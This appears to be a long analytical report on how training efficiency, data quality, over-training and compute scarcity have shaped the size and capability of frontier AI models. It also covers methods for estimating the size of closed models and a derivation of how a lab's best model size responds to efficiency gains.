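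Better training data may be more important than either. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared old and new model designs, and old and new training text, at small scale. The text ranged from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, to much larger and more carefully filtered collections from 2025. Better text explained more of the gain than better models did, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may explain part of the gap between their total and the 22,000.

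Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses a working figure of a threefold gain in training efficiency each year, with a range of two to six, but acknowledges that other assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The threefold figure is best treated as a rough average. Combined with hardware improvements, it means a dollar buys about four times as much training each year as the year before. Algorithms and data account for nearly four fifths of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

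### Magic's fiftyfold saving

Some efficiency gains reported in 2026 are much larger than this average. In September, the AI company Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times fewer operations. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the compute would cost about $0.5 million. A run ten times as large, at about $4 million, gave a lower loss than any open base model. Magic estimates that reaching that loss with DeepSeek's methods would cost over $100 million.

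Magic compared the models' losses on text excluded from its training data, including private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to math problems. It fitted a scaling law to its own models and used it to estimate how much compute each would need to match a given open model. Magic credits the gain to tens of changes to the model's design, optimizer, training objective and data.

The comparison has a problem, which is that DeepSeek over-trained V4-Pro and so used more compute than its loss required. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives an estimate of how much more:

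1. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, V4-Pro has a parameter term of 0.092 and a data term of 0.024, or 0.116 together.
2. A compute-optimal model with the same total would have 174 billion parameters and train on 3.1 trillion tokens.
3. Training it would take 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, about three times as much.

Over-training could therefore explain a factor of about 3 in Magic's ratio, leaving a factor of about 16. Its share is probably smaller, because this calculation ignores the experts that are inactive for any one token. The geometric mean of V4-Pro's active and total parameter counts is 280 billion. If V4-Pro behaves like a dense model of that size, over-training explains a factor of only 1.4 and leaves 34. Both estimates assume that Magic's own models are close to the compute-optimal size, and over-training would explain even less of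 the ratio if Magic over-trained them too.

Magic's results for other models suggest that over-training is not the main explanation. The table shows how many times more compute each open model used than Magic's methods would need, and how much of that gap over-training could explain if only active parameters count.

| Open model | Code | Research papers | Mathematics solutions | Explained by over-training | Left over, for code |
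|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48× | 45× | 127× | 3.0× | 16× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29× | 24× | 72× | 6.8× | 4× |
| Kimi K2 | 31× | 41× | 58× | 2.5× | 12× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47× | 35× | 15× | 2.2× | 21× |

V4-Flash has lower ratios than V4-Pro in all three columns, even though it is by far the most over-trained of the four. If over-training were the main cause, V4-Flash would have the highest ratios.

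The choice of training data probably explains more. Magic's advantage over V4-Pro was 120-fold on computer science papers but only 21-fold on mathematics papers, whereas a better optimizer or model design would probably help more evenly. Magic wants to build models for coding and AI research and deliberately gives low priority to subjects such as local news and sport, while DeepSeek trains for general use. The fiftyfold figure is therefore good evidence that a lab can train a strong coding model with far less compute, but it overstates the gain for a model that needs broad knowledge.

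Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, reported a smaller gain, close to the historical rate. *Kimi K3* puts the model's overall scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains scaling efficiency as how much the model improves for a given amount of compute. Moonshot credits new forms of attention, a sparser design that activates 16 of 896 experts, and better training methods and data. If the 2.5-fold gain holds for code, Magic's methods would still be about 12 times as efficient as Kimi K3's.

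Over-training can also hide progress. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose base version is about as good as V4-Pro's at knowledge, reasoning and coding. It uses at most 16 billion parameters for each token and trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took at most 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2.2 times less than V4-Pro's. The new model is also much more over-trained than V4-Pro, at 2,800 tokens per active parameter. By the corrected fit, compute-optimal versions of the two would differ about 5.5-fold in training compute. This estimate extrapolates far outside the range of the fit and leaves out 196 billion parameters that the new model has in a separate memory.

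## Why did frontier models shrink after GPT-4, and have they grown again?

Frontier models grew until 2023 and then appear to have shrunk. Cheaper training alone would have kept them growing, since a dollar buys about four times as much training each year as the year before. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about 1.8 trillion, a figure that Erdil uses but OpenAI has not published. At that pace, the largest models would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, but Erdil estimated that the best ones had only a few hundred billion.

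### How outsiders estimate the size of a closed model

Most leading labs keep the size of their models secret, but the models' prices and speeds give some clues. To write each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. At one byte per parameter, writing 100 tokens a second means reading 20 terabytes a second for a 200-billion-parameter model and 180 terabytes a second for a 1.8-trillion-parameter model. A lab can split the reading across more chips, but that costs more, and the chips lose time exchanging data. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for a single request, but a busy service handles so many requests together that it uses most of the experts anyway.

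Erdil used the prices and speeds of late 2024:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to 55 | – |
| GPT-4o | $10 | 100–150 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | about 400 billion |

Erdil calculated how cheaply a lab could serve GPT-4, and smaller versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. Given its price and speed, GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size was harder to estimate. With a very efficient setup, Anthropic might barely have broken even on a model as large as GPT-4, but Erdil assumed that it charged well above cost, which would imply a smaller model.

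Erdil thought the GPT-4o estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Outsiders have to guess the lab's profit margin, chips and software, and a model's speed depends on more than its size. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has several times the throughput of Kimi-K2.6 despite having more active parameters.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate model size with a method that does not depend on how a lab runs its models. A model cannot work out the year in which an obscure museum opened the way it can work out the answer to a maths problem, so it has to store the year in its parameters. Earlier experiments found that each parameter can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits. The number of obscure facts a model can recall therefore sets a minimum for its size.

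Li assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on subjects such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and later dropped 89 because they were ambiguous or wrong. Li then tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their scores rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of size:

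score = 15.9 × log₁₀(N) + constant

Ten times the parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, N is the total number of parameters, which predicts factual recall better than the active number does. Li used the same line in reverse to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

To check the method, Li left out one open model at a time and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 either side of the estimate. That is wider than the error Erdil suggested for price and speed.

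Some models also score much higher or lower than their size would suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering, which would raise its estimated size twelvefold under the formula. Models that often decline to answer score too low for their size. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus series fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes this drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

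The two methods give different estimates of how much smaller GPT-4o was than GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's questions and GPT-4o scored 65.4%. On Li's line, those scores correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters, which would make GPT-4 only 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o. Erdil's figures make it nine times as large. If the errors in Li's two estimates are independent, the 90% range for the ratio of GPT-4's size to GPT-4o's is about 0.3 to 8, just short of Erdil's figure. GPT-4o's price and speed are good evidence that it was smaller than GPT-4, but a ninefold drop is far from certain.

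### Why labs chose smaller models

Erdil gave four causes for the change:

- **Demand:** After ChatGPT and GPT-4, labs had far more users than they had planned for, so it made sense to over-train smaller models. They also used distillation to improve them.
- **The Chinchilla law:** For 100 times the compute, Kaplan's law recommends a model 29 times as large, and Chinchilla's only about 10 times.
- **Reasoning:** A model used to be fast enough if it kept up with a human reader. One that writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees has to be much faster.
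- **Synthetic data:** Labs increasingly train on text that other models write. They can use a lot of compute to produce each of these tokens, which raises the total compute behind a model without adding parameters.

Erdil did not estimate how much each cause contributed. Meta said it had over-trained the smaller Llama 3 models to make them cheaper to run, which supports the first cause. The second is less certain because Hoffmann and colleagues published their scaling law about a year before GPT-4's release. It helps explain why later models were smaller only if OpenAI had settled on GPT-4's size without using it.

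Erdil also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. If so, the models on sale shrank, but the largest models that labs trained may not have.

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. Better chips make large models more affordable, and small ones may lose track of long tasks however many tokens they use. Erdil made two forecasts in December 2024:

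1. There was about an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.
2. There was about a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

The second forecast was partly about customers' budgets. Erdil calculated that existing chips could serve a model with around 100 trillion parameters for about $3,000 per million output tokens. At that price, using the model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person, so Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer.

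### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the product of a large pretraining run, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Epoch AI's Josh You suggested that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the AI publication Transformer).

GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than the one before it. Until then, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation.

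Epoch AI's main explanation is that post-training had become a much better use of compute. New reinforcement learning methods let a lab reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, though the saving depends on the test. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get an equally good model.

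OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but developing them takes many experiments, and each one needs more time and compute with a larger model. OpenAI would also have needed more post-training data. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not have time for this, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

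OpenAI also had too few chips to continue the old trend. According to leaked data that Transformer cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as powerful, so using 100 times GPT-4's compute would take roughly 800,000 H100s for the same period. According to an estimate by You, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and it needed many of those to serve users and run experiments.

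Labs do not always put efficiency gains into larger training runs. With GPT-5, more efficient post-training let OpenAI build a better model with a smaller final run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary, because post-training could not keep growing so quickly once it took up much of the training budget. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

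### Larger training runs in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that it costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. Todd also thinks an unusually large increase in training compute may explain why it did better on agentic coding than Anthropic's previous trend.

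Price is weak evidence of size here. A lab can charge more for a model with no close competitor, and Todd notes that the cost of renting chips had just risen 30% in four months.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company credits years of research and ambitious investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites another outlet, says the training run was the largest in OpenAI's history and that OpenAI pretrained the model on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas.

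That would be at least four times as many chips as GPT-4 used. If they were H100s and the run lasted equally long, Astra's pretraining would have used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Newer chips or a longer run would raise the figure, but if compute had kept growing a hundredfold per generation, GPT-6 would have used 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

Astra's size is unknown. Unconfirmed online posts put GPT-6 at 10 trillion parameters. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra, five times what it charged for GPT-4o in late 2024. The price difference alone would suggest about a trillion parameters, but the chips, the software and probably the profit margin have also changed, so the real figure could be several times higher or lower.

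### OpenAI's measurements of its base models

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is a model after pretraining but before post-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that labs should compare their models by loss and use it to inform shared safety standards, but acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

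The chart shows log-perplexity, another name for the loss. It covers 13 models, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the AI evaluation organisation METR. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarizes Pachocki's post. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens.

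| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra and colleagues found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The slower rate adds up to a drop of only about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. OpenAI's base models therefore made little lasting progress for almost three years after GPT-4.

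Mowshowitz (2026) reads the chart the same way in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, and steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So OpenAI trained a much better base model in early 2025 and then released GPT-5 with a weaker one. This fits Epoch AI's account, in which post-training more than made up for the smaller pretraining run.

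The measurements have several weaknesses as evidence about pretraining:

- **Tokenizer:** OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 would become about 1.01 with no change in the model's ability. This could hide real progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the fast improvement in 2026.
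- **Type of text:** Newer models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of open models on code, web text and other material. The results correlated strongly, which suggests that the choice of text matters little.
- **Sample size:** OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test on, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this.

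Readers also cannot infer a model's size from its loss, because a lab can lower loss with more parameters, more tokens, better data or better algorithms. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as proof that pretraining still works, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from greater efficiency.

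gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that it was both. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, just as the loss began to fall quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier training runs had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. The author, who writes under a pseudonym, presents this as the default explanation rather than an established fact.

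If gw is right, GPT-5 was small partly because OpenAI did not know how to train a larger model well. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had a better use for its compute, in post-training. Both could be true, but they differ on whether better pretraining would lead to larger models. A lab that cannot get a large run to work needs better training methods before it can build a larger model, while a lab that prefers post-training may keep its model small even if pretraining becomes more efficient.

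Anthropic published its own curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also reports a falling loss at Anthropic, where he is now chief science officer. His 2020 paper introduced the first influential scaling law. He describes loss as an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

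In Ivanov's analysis of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Epoch AI's capability score rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same base-model loss. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. The measure therefore leaves out about half of the progress in open models, which came from something other than better prediction in the base model. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of closed models.

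### How the forecasts turned out

Li's estimates are the most systematic evidence about the size of closed models since 2024.

| Model | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.8 trillion | 0.3–2.7 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
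| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

The first four models came out in 2025 and belong to the generation covered by Erdil's first forecast. Three of the four central estimates are above GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters, but all four ranges include it. For GPT-5 and Grok-4, the estimates make it only slightly more likely than not that the model was larger than GPT-4. Li's method also seems to underestimate GPT-4, at about 620 billion, and its estimates for all four models are above that. The forecast was therefore more likely right than wrong, but the evidence is far from conclusive. GPT-5 came out in August, slightly later than the forecast, which had said the first half of the year.

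The evidence for growth is better by 2026. Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5 is more than twice the one for GPT-5, and Li considers GPT-5.5 a real increase in scale, unlike the releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's loss measurements, which come from a different kind of test, also put GPT-5.5 well ahead of GPT-5.2. However, Li's highest estimates are the least reliable, because Li had only two open models with a trillion or more parameters to calibrate against.

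Erdil's second forecast runs until about mid-2028. A model ten times GPT-5's estimated size would have about 20 trillion parameters. No estimate for a released model is close to that, so the forecast has held so far. But if Claude Mythos Preview was five times as large as its predecessor, another fivefold increase would be enough to prove the forecast wrong.

Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 appears to have come true. If Astra was the largest training run in OpenAI's history, it used more compute than GPT-4.5.

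### Which causes still apply

Labs could switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's only once, and that switch gives them no reason to make their next models smaller. Erdil also thought the sudden jump in demand after ChatGPT was a one-off, because demand was unlikely to exceed labs' plans by so much again. Early reinforcement learning improved models with little compute, but this was temporary too, since post-training now uses a substantial share of some labs' compute. The shortage of chips for large runs eased as new data centres opened, but a lab would face it again if its training runs grew faster than its supply of chips.

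Demand is still high, and labs still have an incentive to over-train. According to Patel and Han, frontier models are trained on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because labs want to save compute both in reinforcement learning and in serving users. That would be about 2,000 tokens per parameter, similar to Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Patel and Han give no source for the figure, which is an upper limit rather than an average.

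Distillation and synthetic data also remain useful to labs that want small models. Long reasoning makes every parameter more expensive to run, but it may favour larger models on the hardest problems.

Open models have grown since 2024 mostly without using more compute per token. When Erdil wrote, one of the two best open models was Mistral Large 2, which used all of its 123 billion parameters for every token. Kimi K3 has 23 times as many parameters but uses slightly fewer than 123 billion for each token.

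## Would more efficient training lead to larger and more capable models?

The argument that more efficient training would lead to larger and more capable models has four premises: capability rises with training compute, labs have less training compute than they could use, a gain in training efficiency works like extra compute, and labs use that gain to train larger or more capable models.

### Capability and training compute

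Training compute predicts capability well across many models, but less reliably for any single one. Mertens and colleagues could explain most of the differences in frontier test scores with training compute alone. But GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and still did not clearly beat the best models from rival labs.

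Good methods can therefore make up for a smaller run, but extra compute still helps a lab that already has them. The premise holds when runs use equally good methods, although the gains are slow. Ho and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute adds about 0.12 points of capability, roughly a tenth of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Is training compute scarce?

For most of 2026, the leading labs behaved as if they could not get enough chips. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent data-centre capacity, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Chip rental prices were also rising.

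Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million. It would have had little reason to spend that much on short-term compute if it had had spare chips.

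Customers' demand for tokens also seems to be growing faster than the supply. Epoch AI (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated how many output tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced at the end of 2025, if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6:

| Length of each request | Supply (output tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
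| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

It estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold. At those rates, even the highest estimate of demand would take about a year and a half to catch up with supply if requests are short. If requests are very long, such as those from coding agents, demand may already have caught up.

The demand figures are rough. They are based partly on the tokens Google processes and partly on usage by the heaviest users at Apple and Meta, extrapolated to software engineers worldwide. Nobody outside the labs knows the size of the models that process those tokens. The supply figures cover only about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

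Then, from late November, multi-year rental prices for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30–40% within weeks, according to the Chinese news service 财联社 (2026) in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌*. The article attributes the fall partly to new American export controls, which left a temporary surplus of chips in the United States, and partly to higher financing costs and delays in building data centres. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers also reported that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers.

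This weakens the premise less than it seems to. SpaceX had cut its prices for small clusters, but Elon Musk, whose company it is, said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. Musk has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX rents out large clusters. But a startup's spare servers can't replace a single site where tens of thousands of chips can train one model.

Money seems to be a smaller obstacle, at least for Anthropic. The company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly 14 times its compute expense for the first half of 2026 (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). OpenAI is less comfortable financially and was on track to burn $45 billion in cash during 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026).

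The second premise is therefore probably true of frontier labs, though less certain than it was in the summer of 2026. It also supports the argument less than it seems to. Serving customers uses many of the same chips as training, so a shortage makes a large model more expensive to serve as well as to train.

### How far efficiency can replace compute

Within a training run, doubling efficiency has much the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Doubling efficiency also has an advantage, because the lab avoids the limits on moving data between a larger number of chips. The two are only roughly equivalent, because some algorithms help more at larger scale and some improve a model much more on code than on other subjects.

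A lab that doubles its total compute can use the extra for anything, but doubling training efficiency only halves the compute needed for training. If training takes half of the lab's compute, that frees a quarter of the total, and if training takes a tenth, it frees a twentieth. The third premise is sound for a single run, but treating a twofold gain in training efficiency as a twofold increase in a lab's resources overestimates its effect.

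### Nesov's argument that labs spend the gain on cheaper models

The strongest challenge to the fourth premise came from the writer Vladimir Nesov in *Musings on LLM Scale (Jul 2024)*. Nesov (2024) calculated that a lab with $100 million could rent 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 80 days, at $2 an hour each, and that with 8-bit numbers this would give about ten times GPT-4's training compute. The calculation used twice the H100's actual speed, so five times is closer.

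Yet the leading models of that summer were much cheaper to use than their predecessors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o cost $15–20 per million output tokens, compared with $75–120 for the original GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus. Nesov inferred that labs had over-trained smaller models. A lab could cut a compute-optimal model's active parameters to a third and get about the same performance by using three times the training compute. Nesov concluded that compute was growing but "mostly goes to reduction of inference cost", and only a little to capability.

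The sacrifice was modest. According to the corrected Chinchilla fit, using three times the compute on a compute-optimal model would have cut the reducible part of the loss by 18%. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it would have raised the model's score by about a sixth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

If labs always behaved this way, more efficient training would make models cheaper but hardly change their capability. Nesov tentatively suggested that labs might do this because they choose whichever model is most useful at the time and spend the rest of their compute on experiments for larger runs. Prices are also indirect evidence of how a lab trained a model.

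Nesov's own arithmetic implies that a lab's training budget still limits a model's capability, even if inference costs limit its size. Shrinking a model to a third of its size took three times the training compute, so over-training is itself a way of using training compute. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model probably took at least twice as much compute as an ideal model with the same loss would have needed. When training gets cheaper, a lab that has settled on a small model can train it on more text to improve it.

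Another reply is that inference costs hardly affect how much compute a lab uses for a frontier training run. On this view, a lab trains on the largest cluster it can get, as soon as its engineers can make it work. It does not need to fix the balance between training and inference in advance, because it can sell the same model for cheap, quick answers and for expensive ones that take many attempts. A gain in training efficiency would then directly increase what the cluster can achieve.

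GPT-4.5 fits this account fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on the size of a Microsoft site in Arizona. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a single site could limit the run even though OpenAI had far more chips elsewhere. GPT-5 does not fit, because OpenAI chose a smaller run after it had already managed a larger one. The largest cluster sets an upper limit on a run, but a lab may have good reasons to stay below it. The reply would also be weaker if one run cost tens of billions of dollars, since the lab would then have to weigh it against other uses of the money.

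Neither reply establishes whether models would have more parameters. If a lab is aiming for a fixed level of quality, cheaper training is a reason to choose a smaller model. If its budget is fixed instead, it can train a better model, which may be larger.

### The best use of an efficiency gain

The following derivation is made here rather than taken from a published paper. It uses the Chinchilla loss law, as Sardana and colleagues did, but fixes the lab's budget where they fixed the loss:

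budget = 6ND/e + 2NT

T is the number of tokens the model will serve, and e is training efficiency, which starts at 1. When e doubles, the same training takes up half as much of the budget. The training share, s, is the fraction of the budget spent on the first term. It is a half if the model serves three tokens for every training token, and a quarter if it serves nine.

1. Adding 1% to the parameters makes both training and inference cost 1% more, so it takes 1% of the whole budget. Adding 1% to the training tokens takes only s% of the budget.
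2. At the best size, the last unit of budget reduces the loss equally whether the lab spends it on parameters or on tokens:

   βB/D^β = s × αA/N^α

   With s = 1, this is the ordinary compute-optimal condition.
3. Now let e rise by 1%, and let n and d be the resulting percentage changes in N and D. The budget stays the same if:

   n + s·d = s

   The condition in step 2 still holds if:

   (1−α)n + (1+β)d = 1
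4. Solving the two equations gives:

   n = β / ((1+β)/s − (1−α))

This n is the elasticity of model size, the percentage by which the optimal number of parameters grows for each 1% gain in training efficiency. The table uses the corrected Chinchilla constants. The last three columns show the effect of doubling training efficiency, allowing for the change in s as the lab adjusts.

| Training share before the gain | Elasticity of N | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss |
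|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.51 | +43% | +40% | −11.6% |
| 50% | 0.18 | +12% | +57% | −7.5% |
| 25% | 0.08 | +5% | +62% | −4.5% |

If training takes the whole budget, the lab divides the efficiency gain almost evenly between parameters and training tokens. If training takes half the budget, most of the gain goes into training the model for longer, and tokens grow nearly five times as much as parameters. This is because the lab pays for extra training tokens only once, while extra parameters make every served token more expensive.

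For a small gain in training efficiency, loss falls by s × αA/N^α for each unit of ln(e), so the benefit for a model of a given size is proportional to the training share. A lab that spends half its budget on training therefore benefits about as much from a 1% gain in training efficiency as from a 0.5% larger budget.

The lab would also do almost as well if it didn't enlarge the model at all. With a training share of a half, keeping the same number of parameters and using the whole gain to train on more tokens would cut the reducible loss by 7.2%, compared with 7.5% for the best combination of parameters and tokens. So more efficient training can make a model more capable without making it noticeably larger.

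If the efficiency gain comes from better chips, "tokens" in the table means actual pieces of text. If it comes from an algorithm that learns twice as much from each token, the table shows how many tokens the old algorithm would need to learn the same amount, and the actual number would fall.

### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest omission is that many improvements, such as faster chips and sparser models that use fewer parameters per token, also make inference more efficient. The table extends the calculation to these cases, showing how much the optimal number of parameters increases when efficiency doubles.

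| Training share before the gain | Training only | Inference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +43% | none | +43% |
| 50% | +12% | +52% | +76% |
| 25% | +5% | +77% | +89% |

Improving inference efficiency increases the best model's parameter count far more than improving training efficiency does, unless training takes nearly the whole budget. When training takes half the budget, doubling inference efficiency makes the best model 52% larger and cuts its training tokens by 18%. Improving both has an even larger effect. So when models grow as "efficiency" improves, the main cause may be more efficient inference.

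The calculation also holds demand fixed, although a better or cheaper model attracts more use. More use brings in money for a larger budget but makes each parameter more expensive over the model's lifetime. If a lab that spends half its budget on training quadruples its total budget, and its served tokens also quadruple, the best model grows by only 23%. If served tokens rise tenfold instead, as total demand seems to be doing each year, the best model shrinks by 41% and trains on 3.5 times as many tokens. This assumes that the cost of serving a token with a model of a given size stays the same. In practice, that cost falls quickly, which would offset some or all of the reduction in size.

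Speed requirements only favor smaller models. If customers will not accept slower responses from a larger model, the lab has to use the whole efficiency gain to train on more tokens, and as the 7.2% figure shows, it gives up little by doing so.

A shortage of text favors larger models. A lab that has no more useful text cannot train for longer, so it has to use the efficiency gain to add parameters. If training takes half of the compute budget, doubling training efficiency would then make the model 33% larger.

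The last omission is experiments. They take up so much of labs' compute that the answer depends heavily on how one counts them.

### How labs divide their compute

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, plus $1 billion as that year's share of research compute costs spread over several years. Epoch assumed the research costs were spread over two years, which implies that OpenAI incurred $2 billion of them in 2024, for a total of about $5 billion on research and training.

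Epoch AI then estimated the total cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3. Its estimate was about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest paid for other work, such as smaller experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

Two Chinese developers show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates from the companies' stock-market filings that final runs took 22.6% of research and training spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Without one family of video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

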